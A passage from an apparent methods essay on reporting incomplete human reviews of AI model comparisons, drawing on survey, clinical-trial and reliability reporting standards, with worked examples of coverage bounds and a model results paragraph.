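GRRAS has no item on missing ratings. *Inter‐Rater Reliability in Pre‐Anaesthetic Airway Assessment*, a plan for reviewing studies of how doctors assess patients' airways, adapts GRRAS to appraise those studies and includes the handling of "missing or indeterminate data". An indeterminate rating in those studies corresponds to a "cannot tell" verdict on a model output.

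Oster and colleagues also show how to report exclusions and replacements. They list why they rejected 48 cases while preparing breast tissue slides for pathologists to diagnose, 40 of them for damaged slides or too little tissue. When a hospital did not send a sample, they took the next case from a random list in the same category of age, breast density and diagnosis. Organisers who have to replace a pair could similarly take the next one from a random list of pairs whose prompts have the same topic and length, as long as they report the replacements and keep the original pair in the planned total.

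Authors can't properly report an agreement study that was poorly designed. In *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)*, Gerke, Möller and colleagues (2018) describe a student who asked for statistical help after data collection. Two people had examined 2,625 tissue stains, and a third had assessed scans of the same arteries. The student had found a standard measure of agreement unsuitable for the data, and nobody had rated anything twice. As far as Gerke and colleagues know, the agreement results were never published. They advise planning the raters, repeated ratings and analysis before collecting data. In an unfinished review, organisers may be unable to create an overlap set once the reviewers have left.

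### What surveys count as a response

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) sets rules for how pollsters report who answered. AAPOR's *Standard Definitions* (2023) quotes its longstanding demand for "a full accounting of the final outcome of all sample cases". Pollsters classify every case as completed, eligible but not interviewed, of unknown eligibility, or ineligible. The response rate is the number of completed interviews divided by the number of eligible cases. AAPOR gives six versions of it because partial interviews and cases of unknown eligibility can be counted in different ways.

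Researchers should decide before collecting data what counts as a complete or partial interview. AAPOR's example thresholds are more than 80% of questions answered for a complete interview and 50–80% for a partial one. Organisers of a model comparison could likewise decide in advance whether a pair with two of its three judgements counts as reviewed.

AAPOR's *Standard Definitions Webinar Final Slides Handout* (2024) sets out two further rules. Researchers must report any substitution of sampled cases. If they release the sample in batches, they must count every case in a released batch, even if nobody tried to contact it. The second rule suits reviews that release pairs in balanced blocks. Suppose organisers plan ten blocks of 30 pairs, finish seven and stop after ten pairs of the eighth. Reviewers have then judged 220 pairs, which is 92% of the 240 released and 73% of the 300 planned. Readers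 need both figures because the first shows how many released pairs were left unjudged, and the second shows how far the study fell short of its plan.

A high completion rate can also hide losses at earlier stages. NORC's *Response Rate Transparency in U.S. Probability Household Panels* (2024) criticises survey companies that keep standing panels of participants for reporting only the completion rate. In one example, the recruitment rate is 10%, the profiling rate 60%, the retention rate 30% and the completion rate for one survey 60%. A company that reports only the last stage gives a response rate of 60%, but multiplying all four rates gives about 1%.

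Expert panels can lose people in the same way. If organisers invite 50 doctors, 20 accept, ten pass a qualifying test and those ten judge 98% of their pairs, judgement completion is correctly reported as 98%. But the verdicts come from a fifth of the doctors invited, and those ten may be unusually interested in AI.

### Standards for AI companies' reports

AI companies publish safety reports, often called system cards, with their new models. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for the part of these reports that covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies to develop it.

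When people grade the model's answers, the summary checklist calls for developers to describe the graders and the grading process and to report how well the graders agreed. When a model does the grading, developers state which model it was and whether anyone compared it with human graders or other automated ones. Developers also report the number of test items and the uncertainty of the results. The summary checklist doesn't cover unfinished human grading, so a developer whose experts graded 70% of the answers could satisfy every line without mentioning the rest.

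The table compares what the five standards require.

| | HEDS 3.0 | The 20 criteria | STREAM summary checklist | GRRAS | CONSORT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned number | Only if preregistered | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Actual number | Outputs with at least one judgement | Items | Items | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons for losses | Failed quality checks only | Data filtering only | No | No | Yes |
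| Treatment of missing data | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Agreement between reviewers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Size of the overlap set | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

CONSORT has no items on agreement because it covers trials of treatments. An organiser could cover every row by combining CONSORT's items on losses and missing data with GRRAS's items on numbers and agreement.

### Which claims each kind of review supports

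The next table shows which claims each state of a review can support. Its figures come from two earlier examples, one with 300 pairs and a 60% win rate for model B, and the other with 1,000 pairs and a human-labelled sample of 100.

| State of the review | A claim it supports | A claim it does not support | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete: 300 of 300 pairs | "Reviewers preferred B on 60% of pairs (95% interval 54–66%)" | "B is more accurate" | The question, the reviewers, the source of the prompts and the treatment of ties |
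| A random part complete: 210 of 300 | "People like our reviewers prefer B on prompts like these (53–67%)" | "B won 60% of all 300 pairs" | Both totals, the method of random ordering and the reason for stopping |
| An unexplained part complete: 210 of 300 | "B won 126 of the 210 pairs reviewed" | "People prefer B" | Missing pairs by kind of prompt, any known reasons and the worst-case bounds (42–72%) |
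| Gaps filled by a corrected model judge: people judged 100 of 1,000 | "We estimate that people would prefer B on 55% of pairs (46–64%)" | "People confirmed the verdicts on all 1,000 pairs" | The size and selection of the human sample, the judge, the correction and the result from human verdicts alone |
| Model judge only | "The judge preferred B on 62% of pairs" | "People prefer B" | The judge's name, version and instructions, any link to the models compared, and the absence of human review |
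| One reviewer per pair | "Reviewers preferred B on 60% of pairs" | "Reviewers agreed that B was better" | The number of reviewers, how many pairs each judged, and that agreement is unknown |

A study can fall into more than one row, in which case the restrictions in each of those rows apply. For example, the unfinished comparison of A and B has an unexplained gap and only one reviewer per pair.

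The second and third rows have the same totals and win rate, but they support different claims because the organisers in the second row know that chance decided which pairs went unjudged. A review whose organisers can't show this belongs in the third row, even if they have no reason to suspect bias.

For the fourth row, the organisers also have to choose how to handle disagreement between reviewers. Lee and colleagues assume for their correction that reviewers either agree or settle disagreements by a fixed rule. If three reviewers judge each pair in the human-labelled sample, the organisers might use the majority verdict or one reviewer's verdict picked at random. These can give very different win rates, so the organisers should state which they used.

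The last row depends on how many people did the judging. If 100 people each judged three pairs, the win rate can represent the group they came from, but if one person judged all 300, it describes that person's taste, even if the confidence interval is narrow.

### "Better", "no difference", "human-validated" and "experts agree"

When reviewers pick the response they like more, "preferred" is more accurate than "better", which leaves out who judged and what they judged. "Better" is justified when reviewers are asked about a quality they can check, such as which of two translations has fewer errors. Even then, the report should name the quality, because a translation with fewer errors can still be harder to read.

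"No difference" needs more evidence than most authors expect, and missing judgements make it harder still to establish. Suppose the organisers want to show that B's share of the planned pairs is between 45% and 55%, and the judged pairs split exactly evenly. If reviewers covered a share $c$ of the pairs, B's share of all of them could be anywhere from

$$\frac{c}{2} \quad\text{to}\quad 1-\frac{c}{2}$$

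The range is exactly 45% to 55% at 90% coverage and 35% to 65% at 70% coverage. Without an assumption about the missing reviews, the claim therefore needs at least 90% coverage and a perfectly even split, even before allowing for chance in which prompts the organisers drew. Most unfinished reviews can support only the conclusion that "we could not tell which model people prefer".

"Human-validated" can mean that people judged every pair, that they judged a random sample, or that they looked at a model's verdicts and raised no objection. The third is the weakest evidence, because reviewers who see a verdict first may simply accept it. Sample size matters too. If people independently check 20 random verdicts and find no mistakes, the model's true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 100 checks and no mistakes, the limit is 3%. A sentence such as "Reviewers judged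 100 random pairs without seeing the model's verdicts, and agreed with the model on 70" tells readers how the review was done and how often reviewers agreed with the model, which "human-validated" does not.

"Experts agree that B is better" could mean that most verdicts favoured B or that the experts gave the same verdicts as one another. If each of three experts prefers B on 60% of pairs, B wins overall, but they may often have preferred it on different pairs. The phrase also suggests that the finding applies to experts in general. Gerke and colleagues advise researchers to decide whether their raters are the only people of interest or represent a wider group. Five colleagues from one hospital can't represent doctors everywhere. Giving the counts is clearer. For example, according to the votes Zhang and Su published for their drama study, all five reviewers gave the same verdict on 54 of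 96 pairs.

### A model paragraph

The following paragraph reports the unfinished comparison of A and B, with invented details about the reviewers and the deadline.

> Reviewers compared models A and B on 210 of 300 planned pairs (70%), with one reviewer per pair and no tie option. The 30 reviewers were office workers who did not know which model had written which response. By the deadline, which the organisers had set in advance, reviewers had skipped 30 pairs and not reached another 60. The queue was not in random order, and 70 of the 90 missing judgements concern long prompts. The results include all 210 judgements. B won 126 pairs (60%): 117 of 180 with short prompts and 9 of 30 with long ones. Weighting by prompt length gives B 53% (95% interval 46–61%), assuming that judgements are missing at random among prompts of the same length. Without that assumption, B's share of the 300 pairs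 could be anywhere from 42% to 72%. These results do not show which model people prefer overall. On the 200 planned pairs with short prompts, B's share is at least 58.5%, even if every missing verdict went to A. Agreement is unknown because no pair had two reviewers.

The paragraph gives three results for B overall (the raw 60%, the weighted 53% and the bounds) because they measure different things. An abstract has room for only one sentence on this comparison, and the safest is probably "B led on short prompts, but too few long prompts were reviewed to compare the models overall". Quoting the 60% alone would mislead readers, even though it is correct.

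The size and result of any follow-up sample would also belong in the paragraph.

### Whether a short paragraph is enough

Belz and Thomson acknowledge that their long reporting form takes real effort, especially the first time, but write that the effort falls with practice and that the gains in rigour far outweigh it. Mei and colleagues note that authors generally complete checklists without outside validation and that peer reviewers rarely audit them. They also accept that teams working quickly may put speed ahead of thorough reporting. They respond that a short passage can hold most of the essential details, and they supply one of about 160 words on their own survey.

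That passage also shows that a short paragraph, though it saves time, can contain mistakes and needs checking as much as a long form does. It gives 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54 on yes-or-no questions, and a kappa of 0.25–0.3 on multiple-choice questions. The main text of the same paper gives 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.51 on yes-or-no questions, and a kappa of 0.52 on multiple-choice questions with a single answer. The passage also leaves out the reduction in the number of papers.

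Evidence from medicine suggests that standards improve reporting but don't guarantee that it is good. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 checklist items than reports in journals that did not. This difference doesn't establish that endorsement was the cause, since careful authors may prefer those journals. Many authors still omit the basic numbers. *Adherence to participant flow diagrams in trials on postoperative pain management* found adequate diagrams in only 240 of 570 trials (42%), although the share had risen over time. Few of the trial reports described how missing data were handled.

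McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM so that third parties can score a company's report against it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies STREAM to three reports from spring 2025. Scorers can identify missing numbers this way, but they can't tell whether the reported numbers are correct.

A paragraph like the one above seems enough for someone who only wants to interpret a result. A laboratory that wants to repeat the study needs far more, including the exact instructions, the interface and the reviewers' training, and the full form is worth the extra work for that purpose. Organisers could therefore publish the paragraph with every result and complete the full form for evaluations that others are likely to rely on or repeat.

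Readers can also easily verify the numbers in the paragraph if the organisers publish a file with one row for every planned judgement, including the empty ones. AAPOR considers such a record as important to a survey as detailed ledgers are to a bank. In the example, the file would contain 210 verdicts, 30 skipped pairs and 60 unreached ones, which anyone could check add up to 300. If the organisers also register the list of pairs before the review begins, they can't quietly shorten the plan afterwards to match what they finished.
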